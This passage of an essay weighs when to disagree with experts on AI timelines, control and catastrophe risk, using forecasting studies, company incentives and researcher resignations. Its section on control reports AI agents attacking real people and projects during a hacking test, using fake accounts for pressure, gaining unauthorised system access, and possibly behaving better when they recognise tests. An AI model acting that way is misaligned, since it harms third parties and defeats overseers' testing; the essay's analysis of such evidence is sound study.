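These results give some support to people who expect powerful AI sooner than most experts do. But experts forecasting in 2026 have had time to learn from the same results and may already have moved their dates earlier. To use the old mistakes to argue for even earlier dates, you would need evidence that experts still haven't adjusted enough.

Experts' failure to consider future systems can't fully explain their low estimates of the risk of catastrophe either. If it did, asking them to imagine much more capable AI would bring their estimates close to those of safety specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel did give higher estimates when it assumed rapid progress, but most members still thought a catastrophe unlikely. They may have found such systems hard to imagine, but if you keep making the explanation vaguer to fit each new result,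 it no longer predicts anything.

### Are the worried people worried because of who joins?

Sceptics explain the disagreement by saying that people who specialise in AI risk, like philosophers of religion, mostly chose the subject because of what they already believed. Such self-selection does happen, but nobody has good data on what AI-risk specialists believed before they knew the arguments well. Even if the sceptics are right, that doesn't make the specialists' arguments any worse, so sceptics still have to answer them.

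The self-selection account also applies to the other side. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that career choices may bias AI researchers towards lower estimates of the danger. People who think a technology could kill everyone may be reluctant to build it. The sceptic's argument could therefore, in Ballantyne's words, "explode in our hands", because it discredits the majority of AI researchers along with the worried minority. To avoid this, the sceptic would have to show that self-selection is stronger among safety specialists. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

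### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out why the two sides disagree. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading, forecasting and discussion. The worried participants were all domain experts. The organisers found them through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

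At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. In some cases, the discussion had little to do with even this small convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

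Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so both came close to meeting Sumner's requirement, yet they still disagreed. By Lewis's test, both sides should now think their arguments are less powerful than they seemed. But the organisers chose these people because they disagreed strongly, and participants within each group may have influenced one another. Their failure to converge is weaker evidence than it would have been from 22 people without firm opinions.

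The groups did agree that powerful AI was coming. The median participant in each gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, but the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. The median sceptic still gave a 30% chance that at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI would happen within the next thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%.

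The Forecasting Research Institute attributes part of the disagreement to the groups' different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Worried participants started from the fact that large mammals often died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on a continent, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Either side can use these differences to explain why the other is wrong.

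A sceptic can say that long arguments are fragile. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of being right given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are right is only 33%. If so, people who trust such arguments should also make worse forecasts on other subjects, but the institute lists that as a question for future research. A worried person can say that expecting slow change is a bad habit when a technology is moving fast. The 2022 tournament gives this mixed support. Assuming little change would have been a serious mistake on AI, but across all the questions, a simple rule that predicted no change beat the individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

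In the same tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk. So forecasters' errors about AI benchmarks don't yet show which side is wrong about catastrophe, and someone who puts its chance at 40% can't use those errors to explain away lower estimates. Saying that frightened people chose the field doesn't let someone who puts the chance at 0.1% explain away higher estimates either.

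Evidence that is new to both sides would be more useful for the control claim, since the main arguments for it have been public for years. The sceptics in the 2023 project said they would take the risk more seriously if METR or a similar group showed that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. An employee who has seen unpublished tests of a new model might have a good reason to depart from outside experts, but people without access to the tests can't check whether the reason is good. Even published results might not bring the two sides much closer. The institute estimated that learning whether such a group finds this ability would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides' estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

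## Checking whether anyone gains by correcting the error

Even if you can explain how the experts went wrong, you still need to explain why nobody has corrected them. If people could have made a lot of money by noticing and correcting the supposed error, you have probably misjudged it. Checking this means identifying who could notice the error, who could act on it, and what they would gain or lose.

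Suppose you think a company's shares are 10% too expensive. Thousands of analysts look for this kind of error, and any of them can act on it without permission. A fund that shorts £100 million of the shares makes about £9 million when the price corrects. Its selling also pushes the price down, so the error has usually gone by the time an amateur notices it. House prices are harder to correct, because someone who thinks a town's houses are too expensive can refuse to buy one but has no easy way to bet on a fall.

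Many professions pay nobody for correcting a standard belief, and sometimes the person who could correct an error never hears about it. A dermatologist once diagnosed Yudkowsky's dandruff as eczema and gave him a steroid cream. The cream didn't cure it, but Yudkowsky assumed little could be done, so the dermatologist probably never learned of the failure. Eight years later, Yudkowsky read that a fungus causes a lot of dandruff. He ordered an antifungal shampoo from Thailand, twice as strong as the version sold in the United States, and the problem largely went away.

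In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky groups the causes of lasting errors under three headings, which are most useful as questions:

- Do the people who make the decision benefit when they get it right?
- Can the people who know better prove it to those who would have to act?
- Could one person or organisation change course alone without losing out?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, an error could survive. But you still need evidence that there is an error, because almost every institution has a bad incentive somewhere.

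### Acting for yourself and taking sides

Hanson's small examples in *Why Be Contrarian?* pass the test easily. When a town's road signs direct through traffic onto a longer route to please residents, the delay falls on drivers from elsewhere, who can't vote there, so officials gain little by changing the signs. But a driver with a map can take the shorter road without persuading anyone, and soon finds out whether it was quicker.

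Investment advice works in a similar way. If an index fund, which holds the whole market, returned 5% a year and an actively managed fund with higher fees returned 4%, £10,000 would grow over 30 years to about £43,200 in the index fund and £32,400 in the active fund. An adviser who earns commission on the active fund has little reason to point this out, but the saver can buy the index fund without reforming the industry. Hanson thinks official advisers also recommend too much medical treatment and education. That is harder to act on, because a patient who knows that doctors overtreat on average still has to guess which treatments to refuse.

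In each example, one person bypasses an institution and acts for themselves. Hanson points out that the saver can't use the same bad incentives to work out which of two disagreeing economists is right. To pick the right side, you have to judge the question better than the experts on the wrong side, which is much harder than judging it better than the general public.

Yudkowsky, who is more hopeful about amateurs, compares picking a side to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race, which is far easier than winning it. But anyone can look up the runners' past times, and there may be no comparable record for experts who disagree about something nobody has yet observed. Hanson also complains that Yudkowsky offers no evidence that his signs of good judgment, such as using Bayes's rule or avoiding well-known biases, identify people who are better at settling disputes.

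Hanson allows a partial exception. If people are reluctant to contradict high-status experts, someone willing to be cynical may be right more often than others when siding with a low-status expert against a high-status one. But Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky is confident mainly because he believes he and his associates care more about the truth than other people do. Hanson has heard this claim from many sides in many disputes, and most of them must be wrong.

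The advantage of acting for yourself also disappears once you need your own institution. Yudkowsky has argued that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute can do better than universities at its kind of research because individual donors fund it and it doesn't have to compete for space in journals. Hanson finds the example telling because the institute also has to work through social institutions. Its researchers may escape the pressure to publish, but they still have to persuade donors to keep funding them.

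### When being wrong pays better

Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* accepts that incentives can pull experts away from the truth. But Lewis doubts that they often leave expert opinion "orthogonal or antiparallel to the truth", meaning unrelated or opposed to it. An adviser on commission may recommend many bad investments, but his recommendation still counts in an investment's favour if a good investment is more likely than a bad one to get it.

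His recommendation could count against an investment if the worst products paid the highest commission. Anyone who wants to believe the opposite of what the experts say therefore has to show that the experts similarly gain by being wrong, not just that they have something to gain besides the truth.

### Who could profit from being right about AI?

Of the three AI claims, the timing claim is the one that markets come closest to being able to correct. An investor who expects powerful AI sooner than others do can buy shares in the companies likely to benefit. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Investors who pay that price must expect AI to earn a great deal of money. But AI could do so without being able to do most human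 intellectual work, so the valuation is only weak evidence for the timing claim.

Companies have a good reason to correct some control failures, because customers want AI that follows instructions. Nolan reported that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI see no inherent conflict between safety and capability. They think more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better, though the consequences can be worse when they don't. But a flaw that appears only in much more capable systems doesn't hurt a company until it builds them. The commercial success of today's models is therefore stronger evidence that they are useful than that the control claim is wrong.

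The catastrophe claim is the hardest to correct by trading, because nobody can collect their winnings after human extinction. A sceptic could pay a worried person now and receive a larger sum later if humanity survives, but the sceptic would have to trust that person to pay. Calm financial markets are therefore very weak evidence about whether the catastrophe claim is true.

### Reasons to play the danger down or up

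AI companies and their staff have obvious reasons to play down the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing share listings in autumn 2026, and many of their employees own shares. Competition adds to the pressure. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that every frontier company underinvests in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much.

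If Benton is right, no company can easily slow down alone, which is the situation in Yudkowsky's third question. This weakens a common argument against the catastrophe claim, that companies would stop if they believed their product could kill everyone. A company that expects its rivals to carry on regardless might continue too, perhaps hoping to do less harm than they would.

Insiders may also lose money or their jobs by sharing what they know. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up OpenAI equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He later told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted with three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist until July, replied that the type of information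 mattered a great deal, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Even if the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other employees from revealing evidence that outsiders could use.

But people can also gain by playing up the danger. Safety organisations raise money from donors who worry about AI, and their staff might need new jobs if the danger turned out to be small. Researchers who give alarming interviews get attention. A company that warns its product could overpower humanity is also advertising how capable the product is. The British politician Darren Jones mentioned claims of "marketing hype" in a letter calling for governments to step in, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

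The marketing explanation is plausible when a chief executive describes a forthcoming model as frighteningly powerful, but it fits other warnings less well. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one, which few companies would choose to advertise. Anthropic's image as the industry's conscience also has drawbacks. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described strained relations with developers, policymakers and partners as the company headed for its share listing.

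Going public also gives a company an incentive to mention risks. Nolan notes that both companies will have to disclose risks in their prospectuses, perhaps including existential ones. Investors can sue a company for omitting a serious risk but are unlikely to sue it for including an unnecessary one. A warning about extinction in a prospectus would therefore be weak evidence of how likely the company thinks extinction is.

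### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. He left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told Axios, in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owned OpenAI equity, but he had criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, so he was not promoting that investment.

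Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity. Suppose one in a hundred researchers who sincerely fear a catastrophe would resign like this, compared with one in ten thousand of those who don't. The resignation would then multiply the odds that Coxon is sincere by a hundred. But it would do much less to show that his fear is correct, because sincere people can be wrong. His sincerity supports the catastrophe claim only to the extent that researchers in his position would be more likely to fear a catastrophe if the danger were real than if it weren't.

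Coxon also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would have to cut corners later if the race continued. His resignation is therefore evidence of what someone who worked close to the technology expects and what his colleagues believe, more than of misconduct he witnessed.

Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of his account. Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Senior staff probably own more shares, so we might expect money to make them less worried. But *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic has presented itself as the safety-minded company since its founders left OpenAI in 2021, so it may have attracted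 and promoted people who were already worried.

In reply, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and supported a lawful, verifiable way for companies to pace their releases together. The first statement could be true even if the whole industry's safeguards were too weak. The second is consistent with Coxon's complaint that companies are stuck in a race, but a company gives up less by supporting a slowdown that would bind its rivals than by slowing down alone. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the heads of several frontier companies called for a slowdown around the same time. Those calls are weaker evidence of alarm than an expensive pause by one company would be.

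Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn’t?*, reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had made the audience receptive, and that an availability cascade may have followed, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

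### David Robinson and Yoshua Bengio

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had helped draft its framework for handling dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. In an October essay for *The Atlantic*, he criticised the company for releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He thinks advanced AI needs precautions closer to those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). But he also called his former colleagues smart, hard-working and trying to make good choices, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). His account of well-meaning staff hurrying from one launch to the next fits an explanation based on incentives better than one that blames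 bad people.

Robinson is a strong witness on how OpenAI prepares its launches. His account gives some support to the catastrophe claim, because careless development makes accidents more likely. But we can't use it to estimate how likely a catastrophe is without also knowing how hard advanced AI will be to control. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. A company would say this whether or not its pauses were long enough, so a record of what it paused, and for how long, would be more informative.

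凤凰网 quoted unnamed online critics demanding that people who resign from AI companies on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they own and have sold. That would be useful, though large holdings wouldn't necessarily count against the person resigning. Someone who still owns shares could lose money by criticising the company, which makes the criticism more credible. After selling them, a person risks little money by speaking out, but also has less reason to flatter the company.

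In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, admitted that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm, which he called "motivated reasoning". His admission shows that love of the work can bias even a leading researcher without any financial incentive. But it is one person's memory of his earlier motives, and because he has publicly changed sides, he also has a reason to see his old view as a bias.

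If many employees followed Bengio's advice, expert opinion inside the companies would become harder to interpret. In a hypothetical company of 100 researchers, where 30 put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and 70 put it at 2%, the average estimate is 10.4%. If 20 of the worried researchers leave, the average among those who remain falls to 5.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who surveyed the company before and after might wrongly conclude that its researchers had found reasons to worry less.

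## Testing your judgment against fast, checkable results

A good explanation of why the experts are wrong doesn't show that your own judgment is better. One way to test it is to make many judgments of the same kind and compare them with what happens. This works only if you get feedback, meaning results that soon show clearly whether a judgment was right. A cook who tastes the soup gets feedback within seconds, but someone who predicts the state of the world in 2100 will probably never get any.

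### When experience produces good judgment

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out to argue about expert intuition and found that they mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders and admired how quickly they could tell that a house might collapse. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in judgment. In the Israeli army, he had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. He remained just as confident about new candidates after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

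In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an intuitive judgment deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the person must have had a good chance to learn them through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses who care for very sick newborns can meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked about particular babies, the nurses identified several clues that weren't yet in the medical literature.

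Picking individual shares fails the first condition, because share prices already reflect any useful public clue. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Good poker players, for example, lose many hands, but their skill improves their chances in each one.

Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. People tend to feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is weak. So you can't use how sure you feel to judge whether your departure from the experts is justified.

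An earlier review by the psychologist James Shanteau helps explain why researchers had disagreed about experts. As Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, pointed out, those who found experts impressive had mostly studied fields such as physics, while those who found them disappointing had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology. Astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges did well in the studies he reviewed. Stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. He listed features of the task that might account for the difference:

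| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they are judging stays the same | What they are judging keeps changing |
| They are judging things | They are judging behaviour |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about what they are looking at |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is hard to predict |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
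| The task repeats | Each task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They can only analyse it subjectively |
| They can break the problem into parts | They have to judge it as a whole |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared among both the good and the bad performers, because they were skilled at some parts of their jobs and not at others. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think most professions have it. It therefore matters whether someone has had feedback on the particular judgment in question. Professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term questions can easily become overconfident about long-term ones.

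Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from wicked ones, where it is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) quotes his example of someone in a kind environment, a meteorologist, who has plenty of current data and a good understanding of how weather develops. His example of a wicked environment is an early 20th-century hospital ward, where a physician seemed to have a knack for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

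### Experts without feedback

These conditions apply to experts as much as to outsiders. If a field's members rarely learn whether they were right, their years of experience give you less reason to defer to them. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that experts and untrained newspaper readers were about equally accurate in their long-term forecasts of political events. Where feedback is lacking, your judgment may therefore be as good as the experts', but that gives you no reason to think it is better.

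If you distrust a field's long-term predictions, a simple rule based on past cases may be a better replacement than your own opinion. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgments with simple formulas or other mechanical rules. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with no clear difference in the other 65.

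You have a stronger case for departing from an expert's advice when you get feedback that the expert doesn't. Yudkowsky knew that the steroid cream hadn't cured his dandruff, but his dermatologist would have learned this only if Yudkowsky had gone back. The failure gave him a good reason to look for another treatment, but it was weak evidence about how well dermatologists treat other patients.

### How many results you need

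Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time. We want to distinguish this person from someone who is only flipping a coin. We also want no more than a 5% chance of mistaking a coin-flipper for a good judge, and an 80% chance of recognising a good judge. For a judge who is right with probability p, the number of questions needed is roughly

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

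The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.842 from the 80% requirement. With p = 0.6, the formula gives about 150 questions. We might require at least 86 correct answers out of 150. A coin-flipper would pass about 4% of the time, and someone who is right 60% of the time would pass about 77% of the time.

| Judge is right | Judgments needed | At one a day | At one every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
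| 55% of the time | about 620 | 20 months | 3,100 years |
| 60% of the time | about 150 | 5 months | 750 years |
| 70% of the time | about 37 | 5 weeks | 185 years |
| 90% of the time | 8 | 8 days | 40 years |

The formula is inaccurate for very small numbers, so the last row uses an exact count. A weather forecaster can discover a modest skill within months, while someone who makes one big prediction every five years could need a whole career to confirm even extraordinary skill.

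The calculation assumes that the judgments are independent. Someone who predicts that AI will do well on 150 tests has largely made one judgment, that AI will improve quickly. If the errors on each pair of predictions have a correlation of 0.1, the 150 predictions are worth only about nine independent ones. The questions also have to be hard. Anyone can be right nearly every time about whether it will rain tomorrow in the Sahara, so a record on questions like that is evidence of good judgment only if it beats a simple rule, such as always saying no.

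### Light bulbs, a diet drink and a lost bet

Yudkowsky recommends checking your results and betting real money on your opinions. In one of several tests of his own judgment, he put up 130 light bulbs in the house when his partner Brienne had winter depression. The idea that bright light could help was not new, but he used an unusual amount of it. Light bulbs are cheap and easy to remove, and the patient should notice within weeks whether she feels better. Yudkowsky counts the experiment as a success.

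A single trial like this is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose you think a treatment has a 30% chance of working for someone. If it works, she has an 80% chance of feeling better within a month. If it doesn't, she still has a 30% chance, because moods change and people often feel better when they expect to. If she improves, the chance that the treatment works rises from 30% to about 53%. If she stops, gets worse, and improves again in a second trial, it rises to about 75%, assuming the trials are independent. But she knows when the lights are on, so her expectations could explain both improvements, and the second should raise the chance by less.

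That may be enough for her to keep the bulbs, since she loses little if they do nothing. But it doesn't show that they would help most people with winter depression, or that psychiatrists were wrong not to recommend them. Researchers would need many patients and a comparison group to find that out.

In 2014 Yudkowsky designed a meal-replacement drink for a very low-carbohydrate (ketogenic) diet, to help him control his weight in the long term. He spent several weeks on research and several months adjusting the recipe. He believed existing recipes had obvious flaws, such as too much manganese, and he may well have been right. But his drink didn't work for long-term weight control either. A recipe can avoid other people's mistakes and still not solve the problem, which he could not have learned just by comparing ingredient lists. This result took longer than the one from the light bulbs, because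 people can easily lose weight for a few weeks and then regain it.

Yudkowsky's third example is a $25 bet he made, at even odds, that physicists would not discover the Higgs boson. They had already ruled out 90% of its possible mass range. He had read fierce criticisms of string theory and doubted that theoretical physicists could predict a new kind of particle with odds better than 9 to 1. If the odds had started at 9 to 1, ruling out nine tenths of the range would have reduced them to 0.9 to 1, or a probability of about 47%. Physicists then found the particle in the remaining tenth, and Yudkowsky lost the bet.

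Yudkowsky says he became much more confident in physicists' other ideas, such as dark matter, and stopped making bets of this kind. But one lost bet at nearly even odds isn't strong evidence. If physicists' theories had justified odds of 99 to 1, the chance of finding the particle in the last tenth of the range would have been about 91%, compared with 47% on his sceptical view. The discovery only roughly doubles the odds that the more trusting view was right. Yudkowsky argues in his defence that one result is far better than none, and that you can always adjust again when the next one arrives. The bet also made his mistake hard to explain away, since he had committed to odds beforehand.

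### AI predictions in 2012

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, applied Shanteau's list to predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The only clearly favourable feature they found was that people expected some errors. Nobody had built such a machine, so most forecasters would get no feedback and had to rely on untested impressions. Armstrong and Sotala therefore expected the predictions to be poor.

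A database of AI predictions made since 1950 contains 95 that include a date. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Thirty-four of the 95 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The data didn't support a popular joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

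The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but this result came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the database had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, and some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. They agreed this was a mistake. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. This difference doesn't show which group was more accurate.

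The error does not affect their argument about feedback. As a remedy, they suggested that forecasters break the problem into parts, build models they could compare with data, and make interim predictions. Some forecasters in their database had done this, but a surprisingly large number had not.

### The timing claim now gets frequent results

Testing your judgment against fast, checkable results is much easier now, because you can write down today what AI systems will score on a dozen tests in three months and then find out. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament got this kind of feedback, and most learned that they had expected too little progress. Anyone who departs from the experts on timing, in either direction, should be able to list their dated predictions and say how they turned out.

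But a forecaster's good record of predicting test scores is only partial evidence about the timing claim, because AI could do extremely well on tests and still struggle with parts of ordinary jobs that the tests leave out. Predictions about how much of a particular job AI will do within a year would test the forecaster's judgment about those parts more directly.

### Partial results on the control claim

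The evidence on control comes from tests of AI systems and from accidents during those tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave several models a hacking exercise with some safety filters off and access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted nine such runs among Mythos 5's 43, which leaves one among the other models' 79.

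The institute then recreated the exercise in simulations to find out why this had happened. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

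This is good evidence that current training doesn't reliably make models respect limits. It is weaker evidence that they have aims of their own, because the model was still trying to complete its assigned exercise. It also doesn't show that the behaviour is hard to correct. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been more aware of being tested.

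If models can recognise tests, safety testing becomes a wicked environment. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test, and in 2% when it does. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 3.8%. If its successor recognises every test, the measured rate will fall to 2%, even though the successor behaves no better in real use. The developers would then get encouraging feedback for a change that made misbehaviour harder to detect.

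The frequency of misbehaviour also depends heavily on what you count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In all four, the instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic first found three of them among about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which gives a rate of one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model little opportunity to break into anything. Anthropic also used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, so the search may have missed misbehaviour that Claude doesn't recognise.

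In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases.

Whether such results support the control claim depends on who predicted them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems in general would behave in certain potentially dangerous ways, so the basic warning came long before the incidents. But he gave no rates or dates, and many different outcomes would have fitted his warning.

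A result favours one side only to the extent that the two sides gave it different probabilities beforehand. Suppose supporters of the control claim had put the chance of an incident like AISI's by the end of 2026 at 90%, and sceptics had put it at 60%. The incident would multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 1.5. If the sceptics had said 10%, it would multiply the odds by nine. People can't reliably reconstruct these numbers afterwards, because once something has happened they tend to think they expected it. Both sides would learn more from the next round of tests if they published their predictions first.

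### No direct results on the catastrophe claim

Nobody can test the catastrophe claim directly before the event, and our survival so far is weak evidence either way. If the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 20%, spread evenly over the years, the risk in any one year is only about 0.3%. Worried people and sceptics are therefore almost equally confident that the next year will pass without one.

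The Forecasting Research Institute looked for indirect tests in its 2023 project with people worried about AI risk and sceptics. Participants searched for "cruxes", questions that would usually be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether a group such as METR would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said that a yes would make them more worried. The question also matters to the worried group, because a no would mean that AI had improved for years without these capabilities appearing. AISI's 2026 incident involved real attacks, but it doesn't by itself answer this question.

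Even this question would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, which isn't surprising. If one question could be expected to bring them much closer, they would probably already disagree less.

The most informative questions also differed between the groups. For worried participants, they concerned progress in alignment research, while for sceptics they concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Neither near-term economic effects nor progress in many AI capabilities seemed to be a strong crux. The frequent results that help test the timing claim are therefore much less useful for testing the catastrophe claim.

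Individuals can still use the method by writing down, before a result arrives, how each answer would change their minds. The institute gives the example of a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a question has a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. For a sceptic at 1%, a different question with the same chance of a yes might raise the estimate to about 3.4% on a yes and lower it to 0.4% on a no. At least half the participants in each group had a question roughly this informative.

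Most of the project's questions will have answers by 2030, and we will then know which side made better short-term forecasts. The institute leaves open how much that result should change our trust in either side's estimates for 2100. The change should probably be modest, because people can be good at short-term forecasts and poor at long-term ones.

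## Limiting how much of a field you reject

Someone with good judgment on one question may have poor judgment on the next, so it matters how much of a field you reject at once. A narrow departure, in which you reject one or two of the field's beliefs and keep the rest, is easier to justify than a sweeping one, in which you reject many together. Less has to have gone wrong in the field for you to be right, and you can still use its data and methods to check whether you are mistaken.

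Imagine that nutrition scientists hold five beliefs about diet, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But errors in a field can have a common cause. All five beliefs might rest on the same questionnaire, which asks people what they ate last month and gets unreliable answers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the field is broken in some such way, and that each belief is then 60% likely to be wrong. To keep the overall error rate at 10%, each belief must be about 7.4% likely to be wrong if the field is sound. The chance that all five are wrong is then

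0.05 × 0.6⁵ + 0.95 × 0.074⁵ ≈ 0.004,

or about 0.4%, nearly 400 times as high as before. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the field is broken. A sweeping critic is therefore really arguing for a common cause, and evidence that the questionnaire is unreliable would help more than five separate rebuttals. Even proof that the field is broken wouldn't discredit everything. The critic should then expect three of the five beliefs to be wrong, and the chance that all five are wrong would still be only 8%.

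A critic can also look for a common cause by checking the beliefs one at a time. In this example, each confirmed error makes it more likely that the field is broken, and therefore that the next belief is wrong too.

| Beliefs checked, all of them wrong | Chance the field is broken | Chance the next belief is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 78% | 48% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |

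One error is a good reason to check the field's other beliefs but not to reject them, because the next belief checked is still probably right. These figures also depend on the critic having chosen which beliefs to check without knowing how they would turn out. A critic who searches 50 beliefs in a sound field should expect to find three or four mistakes, and these would not be evidence of a common cause.

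### Choosing where to disagree

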